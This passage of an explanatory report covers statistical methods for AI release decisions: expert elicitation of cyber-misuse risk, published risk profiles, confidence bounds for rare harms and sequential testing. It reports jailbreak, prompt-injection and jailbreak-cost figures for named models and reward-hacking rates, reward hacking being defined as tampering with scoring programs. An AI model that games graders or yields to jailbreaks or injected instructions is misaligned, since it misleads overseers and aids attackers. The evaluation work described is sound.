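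The trial's result is also out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was running, and developers had released stronger models by the time the results came out, six months after the trial ended. A developer that waited for a trial like this before every release would have to slow its releases considerably. If it relied on an older trial, it would have to argue that the new model offered no more help than the old one.

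### Asking experts

Some factors can't be measured by experiment. Nobody can run a controlled trial of elite state hackers, and criminals don't report how often they fail. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early AI risk models must therefore rely heavily on expert elicitation, which means collecting experts' judgements in a structured way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this to estimate the risks of power plants.

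SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public attempt to turn AI test results into estimates of harm. It presents nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by top state agencies. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success.

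An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, so small improvements compound. An attack with eight steps, each 80% likely to work, succeeds about 17% of the time. If AI raised the chance for each step to 90%, the attack would succeed 43% of the time. Errors in the estimates compound in the same way.

An expert reviewed each model's baseline, the figures for a world without AI. To estimate how AI would change those figures, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study of one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The experts saw tasks of increasing difficulty from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For each task, they considered how an AI able to complete it would affect a given factor, such as the number of attackers. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible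 values, their confidence in that range and their reasons. After discussing the answers in an online workshop, they estimated again. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert had to provide about 50 sets of estimates per round.

A Monte Carlo simulation combined the answers. It picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated the process many times. The spread of the results represents the experts' uncertainty. Using one expert at a time preserves the correlation between that expert's errors, such as when someone overrates AI on every factor.

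This was too much work to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, its probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and its estimates of the increase in total risk could be less than a tenth of the humans'. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

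With the AI available in late 2025, estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but the researchers also identify a statistical cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. A long upper tail raises an average, so cutting it off can make risk appear to fall even if the best guess hardly changes.

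Phishing showed the largest increase from current AI. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, the skill of manipulating people that phishing depends on, so the experts had to extrapolate from a model's hacking ability to its skill at deception. The benchmarks are also quickly becoming too easy. The study put the state of the art on Cybench at 55% of tasks, while Anthropic reported 82% for Claude Opus 4.5 on a subset of them in November 2025. The experts' estimates cover more capable systems, up to one that can complete every task, but the benchmarks cannot distinguish between models beyond that point, even if some are much more dangerous than others.

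For the release rule, the biggest omission is h, the rate at which attackers get the AI's help. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, reasoning that determined people can currently get past most safeguards. Setting h to 100% in the hospital example would give 20 added attacks a year instead of 0.4. They suggest adding a factor for access as safeguards improve. The uplift trials also switched safeguards off, so published work has mostly studied how much the AI helps someone who already has access. A release decision would need to combine that with a measured value of h.

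The laboratory trial provides a rare check on how good experts are at this kind of estimate. In a companion study to the one by Hong and colleagues, specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The observed rates were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the forecast for the AI group was about five times too high. When planning the trial, however, the researchers underestimated how many people would manage to grow cells without AI. Because the errors go in both directions, a regulator can't correct for them simply by assuming that experts are alarmist.

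### False precision

Critics object that multiplying guesses produces a number that looks like a measurement. An estimate of 0.4 attacks a year looks like an aircraft failure rate, but the failure rate may be based on millions of hours of flying. Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when used to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate resources. If a government compared an estimate for cyberattacks with one for pandemics, the difference might reflect the temperaments of the two groups of experts rather than a difference in risk.

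SaferAI argues in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that companies already estimate the risk of harm but don't publish their estimates. The post describes a typical argument about whether a company's safeguards are sufficient. One person says that a scenario could kill more than a million people, and another puts its probability at 5% and considers that tolerable. They discover only then that they disagree about how much risk to accept. If a company publishes only a capability threshold, outsiders have no probability to dispute. The post adds that early risk estimates for nuclear power were poor too, and improved because experts had to publish their methods and answer criticism.

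Someone who sees only that 2.8 times is acceptable under Anthropic's thresholds can't tell whether the analysis behind them assumed ten would-be attackers a year or a thousand. In the hospital example, a developer that halved its estimates of both N and the gain from help would raise its limit from 0.5% to 2%, and the model that failed would be right at the limit. Others could challenge the developer's factors if it published them before testing, but they wouldn't notice the change if it published only the 2%.

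*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes making this kind of disclosure compulsory. Developers would have to list the assumptions that connect their tests to a claim of safety, such as that analysts have considered every relevant threat, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail the dangerous ones, and that evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities. Outside experts would review these assumptions, and a developer that couldn't justify them would have to stop development. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify some of them for misuse, where evaluators can study what human attackers do. They see no clear way to do so for AI systems that act on their own, because such a system might cause harm in a way no human would think of.

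SaferAI's reply is a good argument for publishing estimates, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate enough to decide whether to release a model. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage. Expert ranges also lack the guarantee of a confidence interval for a test rate, because an expert who is "95% sure" may be wrong far more than 5% of the time.

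These errors have less effect on comparisons between two versions of a product, since halving h halves the added harm whether there are 300 attempts a year or 3,000. A limit on total harm also requires an estimate of the number of attempts, which for now has to come largely from expert judgement.

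## What should a published risk profile contain?

A release condition constrains a developer only if people outside the company can check the result. A published risk profile would let them do this by listing one model's behaviour rates and harm estimates, with their uncertainty and test conditions. To interpret a rate, readers also need to know the number of trials and whether the testers were professional attackers or a script that made direct requests.

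A profile for the hospital example might look like this, with invented entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and date | Version 4.1, the version planned for release, tested 1–12 October |
| Safeguards | Refusal training and an output filter, as deployed |
| Behaviour and severity | Working help with an attack on hospital computers; at least $10 million in damage per successful attack |
| Source of scenarios | An outside security firm, working from past attacks |
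| Elicitation | Standard hacking tools and the 30 best jailbreaks from two weeks of searching |
| Scenarios and runs | 200 scenarios, 10 runs each |
| Harmful results | 20 of 2,000 (1%) |
| Upper confidence bound | 1.8% at 95% confidence, from resampling whole scenarios |
| Worst scenario | 8 harmful results in 10 runs |
| Persistent attackers | Testers got help in 24 of 200 scenarios within 50 attempts (12%) |
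| Grader | A language model; experts confirmed all 20 harmful results and found 1 more in a sample of 400 answers it had passed |
| Without safeguards | 1,240 of 2,000 (62%) |
| Limit | Upper bound below 2% per run, set on 1 September |

This model meets its limit, because 1.8% is below 2%. A regulator who read the whole profile might still hesitate, because in one scenario the model helped the attacker eight times out of ten. The grader's one miss in 400 also suggests that about five of the 1,980 answers it passed were harmful, which would raise the rate from 1% to about 1.25%.

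### Recording the test conditions

The profile has to identify the exact model, settings and date because developers keep changing their products. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on a test of biological safeguards change from day to day, which is evidence that developers are adjusting their filters. A single setting can also have a large effect. When Cisco (2026) turned on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast and changed nothing else, the success rate of attacks spread over several messages fell by about 45 percentage points.

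Results without safeguards can expose a weakness that the finished product hides. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of one OpenAI model, including an early one tested with the biological filters around the model switched off. That variant rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, while every variant with the full safeguards refused them. On this test, the product depended almost entirely on its filters. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request even without the filters. Tests of only the full product would have shown a perfect score before and after the fix.

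The tools, prompts and number of attempts a model is given can also change its score greatly. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it as about 0.72 after allowing the model several attempts. Outside researchers raised a Meta model's score on one set of hacking tasks from 5% to 100%. A profile should list these testing conditions so that readers can judge whether a low score means the model lacks the ability or the test failed to reveal it.

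Counts let readers compute their own confidence intervals, which helps because published ones are often unclear. Arawjo observes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that the error bars AI developers draw usually extend one standard error each way, often without a label. Such a bar captures the true value only about 68% of the time, and a 95% interval is about twice as wide. For example, if a rate is reported as 3% ± 1% and the 1% is a standard error, the 95% interval reaches almost 5%. That exceeds a limit of 4.5%, even though the reported range does not.

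The limit should appear beside the result, with a date to show that the developer set it before testing. OpenAI fixed its thresholds before testing how persuasive GPT-4o was. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) recounts that the model's voice was rated low risk and its text only "marginally" crossed into medium risk. OpenAI's scorecard, however, gave the single label "Medium", which readers could easily remember without that qualification.

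### A public tracker

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026, is the closest thing to a public collection of risk profiles. It reports on 78 models across 17 benchmarks, though not every model has results on every benchmark. It has results on chemical and biological misuse for 54 models and on reward hacking for 20. Reward hacking means cheating at an ordinary task, for example by tampering with the program that scores it.

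| Model (November 2026) | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The misuse figures are the chance that a jailbreak gets past the safeguards in one attempt. The reward-hacking figures are the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports far higher cheating rates for other models on that test, including 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

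The tracker covers several of the fields in the invented profile. Faisal reports that the reward-hacking scenarios span 11 environments, that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, and that the interval for Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. A developer with a limit of 5% would pass on the reported rate but fail on the upper end of the interval. The tracker's front page, however, lists the percentages without intervals or graders, so a reader has to look further to learn how uncertain they are. It also shows them beside other models' scores rather than a limit, so a customer can tell which model did better but not whether either was safe enough to release.

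### What an average hides

GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% is an average of 25 scenario rates, so those rates add up to 20 percentage points. The model may have cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and in none of the others, or very occasionally in several. A model with an average of 4.1% could cheat every time in one scenario and almost never in the other 24. A company that used the model only for that task would see it cheat every time, and an attacker who knew about the weak scenario would target it.

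Averages over different kinds of attack have the same problem. Cisco found that the success rate of a single strategy could differ between models by 80 to 89 percentage points, and recommends tracking each strategy separately even for models with a low average. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, where members of the public tried to break models' safeguards, 2.8% of attempts succeeded overall, but the rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%.

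A profile should therefore give the worst scenario as well as the average, but the worst scenario's measured rate can overstate the danger. If all 200 scenarios in the invented profile had a true rate of 1%, chance would more likely than not produce at least one with two or more harmful results in ten runs, though it could hardly produce one with eight. Evaluators can settle doubtful cases by running new trials of the worst scenarios.

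### Persistent users

Many headline rates describe a single attempt, which understates the danger from someone who keeps trying, as in the hospital example. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Here 1 − p is the chance that one attempt fails, and (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k fail. GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate per attempt is 1.4% on chemical misuse. Since 0.986^50 is about 0.49, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 51% of the time. On biological misuse, where the model's rate is 2.9%, the attacker would succeed at least once about 77% of the time. A developer would need a rate of about 0.04% per attempt to keep the chance of any success over 50 attempts below 2%.

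The formula can err in either direction when attempts aren't independent. If 2% of jailbreaks work 70% of the time and the rest never work, the average success rate is still 1.4%. But an attacker who picks one jailbreak at random and repeats it 50 times succeeds only about 2% of the time. One who switches to a new jailbreak after each failure succeeds 51% of the time, as the formula predicts, and one who learns from the refusals may do better. The developer may also ban the account before the attacker reaches 50 attempts. In the invented profile, the formula would predict 39% from the 1% average, but the testers succeeded in only 12% of scenarios because the model's failures were concentrated in a few of them.

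Gray Swan's contest provides evidence of this unevenness. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, an average of more than 1,200 each, and broke a model's safeguards 157,308 times. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. If every message had independently had the overall 2.8% chance of success, almost anyone who sent 200 would have succeeded at least once. Many of the others probably gave up early, but the successful participants must still have been more skilled or have found methods they could reuse.

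Some evaluators directly measure how often persistent attackers succeed. Gray Swan does this for indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads while working. Faisal reports a 94.3% success rate over 15 attempts against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, instead estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted. Regulators can compare this cost with what real attackers could afford, though it may drop sharply once somebody publishes a new jailbreak.

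### Do developers' reports support their claims?

Developers publish much of this kind of evidence in system cards, but their practices vary widely. After consulting 23 experts, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a common standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological ability in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Its 28 criteria include the model version, active safeguards, elicitation, number of questions and runs, uncertainty and grading. They also include items missing from the invented profile, such as human experts' scores, the time staff had to interpret results before release, and any notable disagreements about what the results meant.

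STREAM has no separate criterion for severity or repeated attacks because it concerns tests of ability rather than attacks on safeguards. It also covers only the quality of reporting, so a report could meet every criterion while describing a poor test. The US standards agency NIST gives more general advice in its AI risk management framework. According to Samadi, NIST warns that developers can oversimplify or game metrics, and it treats documenting residual risk as a way to tell users about possible harm.

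McCaslin and colleagues also warn about selective reporting. If a developer independently tested 20 versions, each with a 5% chance of wrongly passing the release rule, and published only the best result, that result would have a 64% chance of passing. The developer should therefore report in the profile how many versions it tested.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard existed. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full, and stating what evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong.

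Details like these can change how a result looks. OpenAI reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and the earlier o1 on a virology test in which the model had to pick one correct answer. When the test's makers required all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, an improvement the easier version had not shown. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

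In 2025, critics argued that developers' reports mostly did not support their safety claims. A company would publish scores that matched or beat human experts, conclude that its model lacked dangerous abilities, and never explain what score would have changed that conclusion. Epoch AI similarly complained that models had quickly reached the top of the publicly described biological tests, and that most of the other tests were too opaque for outsiders to tell what they measured.

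By late 2026, developers had answered part of this criticism. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts its biological tests by the capability threshold they inform and lists purely informational ones separately, so readers can see which tests matter for which decision. The card also describes a test in which the model predicts the outcomes of unpublished biology experiments, and reports that the 21 results came from seven academics (quoted in Turner, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). Outsiders also have a larger role. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, and SecureBio published its own account of the tests on GPT-6.2 Astra.

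The complaint about reasoning is still valid, because a report can contain every relevant number and still leave readers unable to work out which result would have stopped the release. Samadi notes that OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold by a holistic judgement of the evidence, and that Anthropic admits it cannot yet specify in advance exactly which evaluations will determine this. Safeguards are no easier for outsiders to assess. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether they are effective or to compare them across models.

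Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. A model can score better and still pose a risk far above any sensible limit.

### What to keep private

Publishing everything would ruin some tests and help some attackers. If test questions get into training data, later models may do well because they have seen the answers, which is why Gray Swan keeps its questions private. A working jailbreak or a detailed description of the worst scenario could directly help an attacker.

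Publishing most of the profile creates neither risk. An attacker learns little from the number of runs, the count of harmful results, the interval, the grader's error rate or the limit. Reed and colleagues argue that developers can usually also publish one sample question, with dangerous details removed, while keeping the rest of the test private. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, any details too sensitive to publish, and include that body's statement in the report. Epoch AI doubts that fear of helping attackers fully explains the current secrecy.

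The outside body should not depend on the companies it checks. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. A regulator that wanted to rely on such results could ask for the private test items and rerun a random sample.

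## How many trials does it take to show that a behaviour is rare?

Evaluators who run n independent trials and see no harmful result can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a model does something harmful in fewer than 5% of trials therefore takes about 60 trials with no harmful result, and showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million. The required number of trials rises if any trial produces a harmful result, or if the developer wants a good chance of passing.

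### A clean record

The release rule is a one-sided statistical test. Evaluators first assume that the model is unacceptable, meaning that its true rate of the behaviour is at or above the limit L. They reject this assumption and allow the release only if a model at the limit would get a result at least as good as the one observed no more than 5% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, set out this test for claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They observe that evaluators rarely produce rigorous evidence that a model can't do something, though they readily produce evidence that it can.

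The simplest case is a test with no harmful results. Like an attacker's repeated attempts, n independent trials all end without harm with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound U is the rate at which this probability is exactly 5%:

(1 − U)^n = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The shortcut 3/n works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Turning the formula round gives the number of clean trials for each limit:

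| To support a rate below | Clean trials at 95% confidence | Clean trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

Making the limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many trials, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more. In the hospital example, allowing for uncertainty about the attackers raises the number of clean trials needed from about 600 to about 3,000.

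A bound applies only to the kind of trial that evaluators sampled. If all the simulated attackers wrote in English, the result supports no claim about attackers who write in other languages. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski) studies when a limited set of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks, and finds that the number of tests needed depends on how much the test environments differ. The table also assumes that trials are independent, but repeated runs of one prompt are not.

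### When some trials go wrong

If a test produces k harmful results, the upper bound is the rate at which a model would produce k or fewer only 5% of the time. If the limit is a 5% rate of harmful results and the test has 100 trials, a model exactly at the limit would produce at most one harmful result 3.7% of the time. A tested model that produces one therefore passes, with an upper bound of about 4.7%. A model at the limit would produce at most two nearly 12% of the time, so a tested model that produces two fails. Its upper bound is about 6.2%, although its observed rate is only 2%.

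A developer that expects some harmful results can plan a larger test. Passing a 5% limit takes 59 trials with no harmful result, 93 with one, 124 with two and 153 with three, so each additional harmful result requires roughly 30 more trials.

The 5% error rate protects the public from a bad model that gets lucky. Developers also have to worry about a good model that gets unlucky. The power of a test is the chance that a model whose true rate is below the limit will pass, and small tests have little of it:

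| Trials | Harmful results allowed | Passes if true rate is 1% | If 2% | If 4% | If 5% (the limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 30% | 9% | 5% |
| 100 | 1 | 74% | 40% | 9% | 4% |
| 234 | 6 | 99% | 81% | 17% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 38 | over 99% | over 99% | 41% | 4% |

A model with a true rate of 2%, less than half the limit, would fail the 59-trial test 70% of the time. With 234 trials, it would fail only 19% of the time. The last column barely changes because the rule keeps the chance of passing a model at the limit to 5% or less, however many trials are run. Running more trials therefore helps a developer with a safe model without increasing the risk to the public.

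Running more trials is an inefficient way to pass a model that is only slightly better than the limit. A model that produces harmful results 4% of the time would need about 2,700 trials to have an 80% chance of passing. It may take less effort to improve the safeguards until the rate is 1%. The improved model would then have an 87% chance of passing a test of 124 trials that allows up to two harmful results.

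Published evaluations often run fewer trials than this. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities were underpowered for the limits their policy claims implied. For instance, twenty trials with no successes support only the conclusion that the success rate is below 14%. A report might present such a result as evidence that a model "cannot" do something that it might still do once in every ten attempts.

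### Error bars in small samples

Many AI evaluations calculate uncertainty with a formula from introductory statistics, which treats the observed rate as if it followed a bell curve:

observed rate ± 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / n)

This formula works well for thousands of trials and badly for a few dozen. If the observed rate is zero, the term after the ± is also zero, so after only three clean trials the formula gives a risk of exactly zero with no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on 80,000 simulated datasets with known true rates. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve for large samples.) With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples gave worse results. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing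 new samples from the data, also did poorly, and its interval also has zero width when every trial is clean.

The choice of formula can determine whether a model is released. With two harmful results in 100 trials, the one-sided version of the bell-curve formula gives an upper bound of 4.3%, so the model passes a 5% limit that it would fail under the exact calculation. A developer using the bell-curve formula would, almost 12% of the time, pass a model whose true rate is at the limit, which is more than double the intended error rate.

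Bowyer and colleagues consider three better methods. The Clopper–Pearson interval is the exact calculation used above, and the Wilson interval is an improved approximation. In the third method, which is Bayesian, evaluators start with a prior, a set of beliefs about which rates are plausible, and update it with the results. If they begin by treating all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely and then see k harmful results in n trials, their updated beliefs follow a standard curve, Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), from which software can calculate an upper bound. For two harmful results in 100 trials, the upper bounds are 6.2% with the exact method, 5.9% with Wilson and 6.1% with the Bayesian method, so the model fails under all three.

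The exact method is probably the better choice for a release rule, although Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or the Bayesian method because exact intervals are usually wider than necessary. Their simulations covered true rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, but a release rule concerns rates near zero, where the Wilson upper bound is slightly too low. The Wilson method would accept 52 clean trials as enough for a 5% limit, and a model with a true rate of 5% would pass all 52 about 7% of the time.

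The Bayesian method gives a probability that the rate is below the limit, which is what people usually want. With the even prior, 58 clean trials make it 95% likely that the rate is below 5%, almost the same number as the exact method requires. But a developer that started confident of a low rate would need fewer trials, and might need none, so a regulator that accepted Bayesian bounds would have to approve the prior before testing.

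Splitting a test into parts also leaves a smaller sample for each part. If the behaviour never appears in 1,000 questions, that supports a rate below 0.3%. But if those questions are spread equally across 20 topics, the 50 on each topic support only a rate below 5.8% for that topic, which matters because an attacker may care about only one topic.

### Stopping early

These bounds hold only if evaluators choose the number of trials before they start. If they instead recalculate the upper bound after every trial and stop as soon as it drops below 5%, a model with a true rate of exactly 5% gets repeated chances to pass, at trials 59, 93, 124 and so on. It has about a 12% chance of passing by trial 181, and with unlimited testing it would almost certainly pass eventually. A developer that fails a test with two harmful results in 100 trials and then runs another 24 exploits the same flaw.

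One remedy is to schedule the looks in advance and divide the permitted error among them. With five looks, evaluators could allow 1% error at each, but they would then need 90 trials without the behaviour instead of 59. Foo and Chang (2026) use this approach for medical risk models in *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction*. In their simulations, only the corrected bounds kept their guarantee under repeated looks. They also show that precision depends on the number of rare events rather than the number of patients. When they applied their method to infant deaths in the United States, 300,000 births were too few to meet their standard for deciding which cases to refer.

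Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which lets evaluators check the results after every trial. The test compares two possible rates of harmful results, such as the 5% limit and the 1% that a developer expects. In a simplified version, evaluators keep a score that starts at 1. They multiply it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, after each clean trial, because a clean trial is slightly more likely at the lower rate. They multiply it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, after each harmful result. The model passes if the score reaches 20. A model at or above the limit has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching that score, however long the testing lasts.

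With this version, a model with no harmful results passes after 73 trials, and each harmful result adds about 39 more. A model with a true rate of 1% would need about 120 trials on average, while a fixed test that it would pass 93% of the time takes 153. The full method adds a lower boundary, at which evaluators stop and fail the model. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their procedure needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed test with the same guarantees when the capability is absent. The saving shrinks or disappears for models between the two rates. At a true rate of about 2.5%, the gains from clean trials and the losses from harmful ones cancel out, so the score may take a long time to reach either boundary.

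Evaluators can also convert a fixed test into one that they may stop at any point, using a method from *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026). After each trial, they calculate the probability that the full test would end in a pass if the true rate were at the limit, and they stop and pass the model once that probability is high enough. Suppose the limit is 5% and the plan allows one harmful result in 100 trials. After 81 clean trials, a model at the limit would have a 75% chance of finishing with a pass. Stopping there saves 19 trials and keeps the chance of wrongly passing such a model within 5%.

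Other methods that permit early stopping can require far more trials than necessary when a behaviour is rare. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a bound meant to hold at every sample size at once. Under its formula, showing that a rate is below 5% would take about 1,220 trials without the behaviour, roughly twenty times the number needed when the sample size is fixed in advance. This is because the formula allows for as much random variation as a 50% rate would produce, which is far more than a rate near 5% produces.

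### Testing for many dangers at once

A developer that tests one model for twenty dangerous capabilities faces the same odds as one that tests twenty versions of a model. A model exactly at the limit on every capability has a 64% chance of passing at least one of twenty independent tests. This matters if the developer treats each pass as a separate result, for example by publishing twenty safety claims or by letting the model answer chemistry questions as soon as it passes the chemistry test. It matters much less if the model has to pass all twenty tests, because a model that is over the limit on even one capability has at most a 5% chance of passing them all.

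Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give two corrections for separate claims. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each of the twenty tests is allowed 0.25%. For a 5% limit, each capability then needs 117 clean trials, about twice as many as without the correction. The Simes correction is less strict. Evaluators calculate a p-value for each test, which is the chance that a model at the limit would do at least as well. They then compare the smallest p-value with 0.25%, the second smallest with 0.5%, and so on up to 5%. In its basic form, the Simes method shows only that at least one of the twenty rates is below its limit, which is not enough to justify a release.

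Requiring a model to pass every test makes it harder for developers to release safe models. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of twenty independent tests has only a 12% chance of passing them all. It would need nearly a 99% chance on each test to have an 80% chance of passing all twenty. A regulator that adds tests to a release condition should expect developers to need more trials on each test.

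### Failures too rare to test for

A popular model may receive a billion requests a day. If one in a million led to a harmful answer, the model would give 1,000 harmful answers a day. Showing that the rate is no higher than that takes three million trials without a harmful answer. Engineers in other fields ran into this problem decades ago.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Such software fails on average once in ten billion hours, so a single copy would take about 1.14 million years to fail, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't solve the problem, because the bugs that remain are the ones that rarely cause failures. Butler and Finelli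 extended the trend in one program's failures and calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that reliability, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to find.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs in use but that engineers can test quickly. If a system gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Language models partly fit this description, since a developer can run thousands of conversations at the same time. But they point out that checking an answer may take longer than producing it. If an expert needed five minutes to judge each of three million answers, the work would take 250,000 hours, which is more than a century of full-time work for one person. An automated grader would be faster but would also make errors.

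Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. If someone with no prior knowledge of a program watches it run for t hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failure is only 50%. The same reasoning suggests that after 3,000 clean trials of an AI model, there is about an even chance of at least one harmful result in the next 3,000. Confidence in much better performance has to come from something other than the test. In one of the paper's examples, engineers who want even odds of a million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand, essentially have to believe that the program meets that target before they start testing.

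Littlewood and Strigini looked for other evidence that could justify such a belief, such as the developer's record. If a development process has produced ten safe products out of ten, an observer with no prior opinion of it would put the chance that the next is safe at 11 in 12. This is far too weak to support a one-in-a-million claim, and it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. They found that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not dramatically.

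Redundancy might also reduce the number of trials needed. If two filters each miss one attack in 1,000 and fail independently, together they miss one in a million, and evaluators could check each filter with a few thousand trials. Software engineers tried this by having separate teams write versions of the same program. Littlewood and Strigini report that the combined versions were more reliable than single ones, but much less reliable than independence would imply, partly because inputs that are difficult for one version tend to be difficult for the others. AI filters probably share this weakness, since an attack disguised well enough to fool one is more likely to fool the next.

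Testing driverless cars raises the same problem. Human drivers in the United States cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* that showing a rate no worse than this would take 275 million miles without a death, which is the 3/n rule applied to miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. But even cars that are safer than human drivers will have some fatal crashes. If the cars were 20% safer, it would take about 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of showing this, and 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet, to have an 80% chance. Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers.

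Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Even with no deaths, that would be just short of the 275 million miles needed. It is more than enough for studying injuries, and Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. But Waymo gathered this evidence by putting the cars on public roads. Kalra and Paddock expected this, and recommended pilot programmes along with rules that regulators could revise as evidence came in. An AI developer could also begin with a limited release and expand it as use without harmful results accumulated, provided that it could detect such results and withdraw the model.

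### Estimating rates that are too low to count

A developer can see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer, as well as the answers it gives. Researchers have used these probabilities to estimate how often rare behaviours occur, with far fewer trials than counting failures requires.

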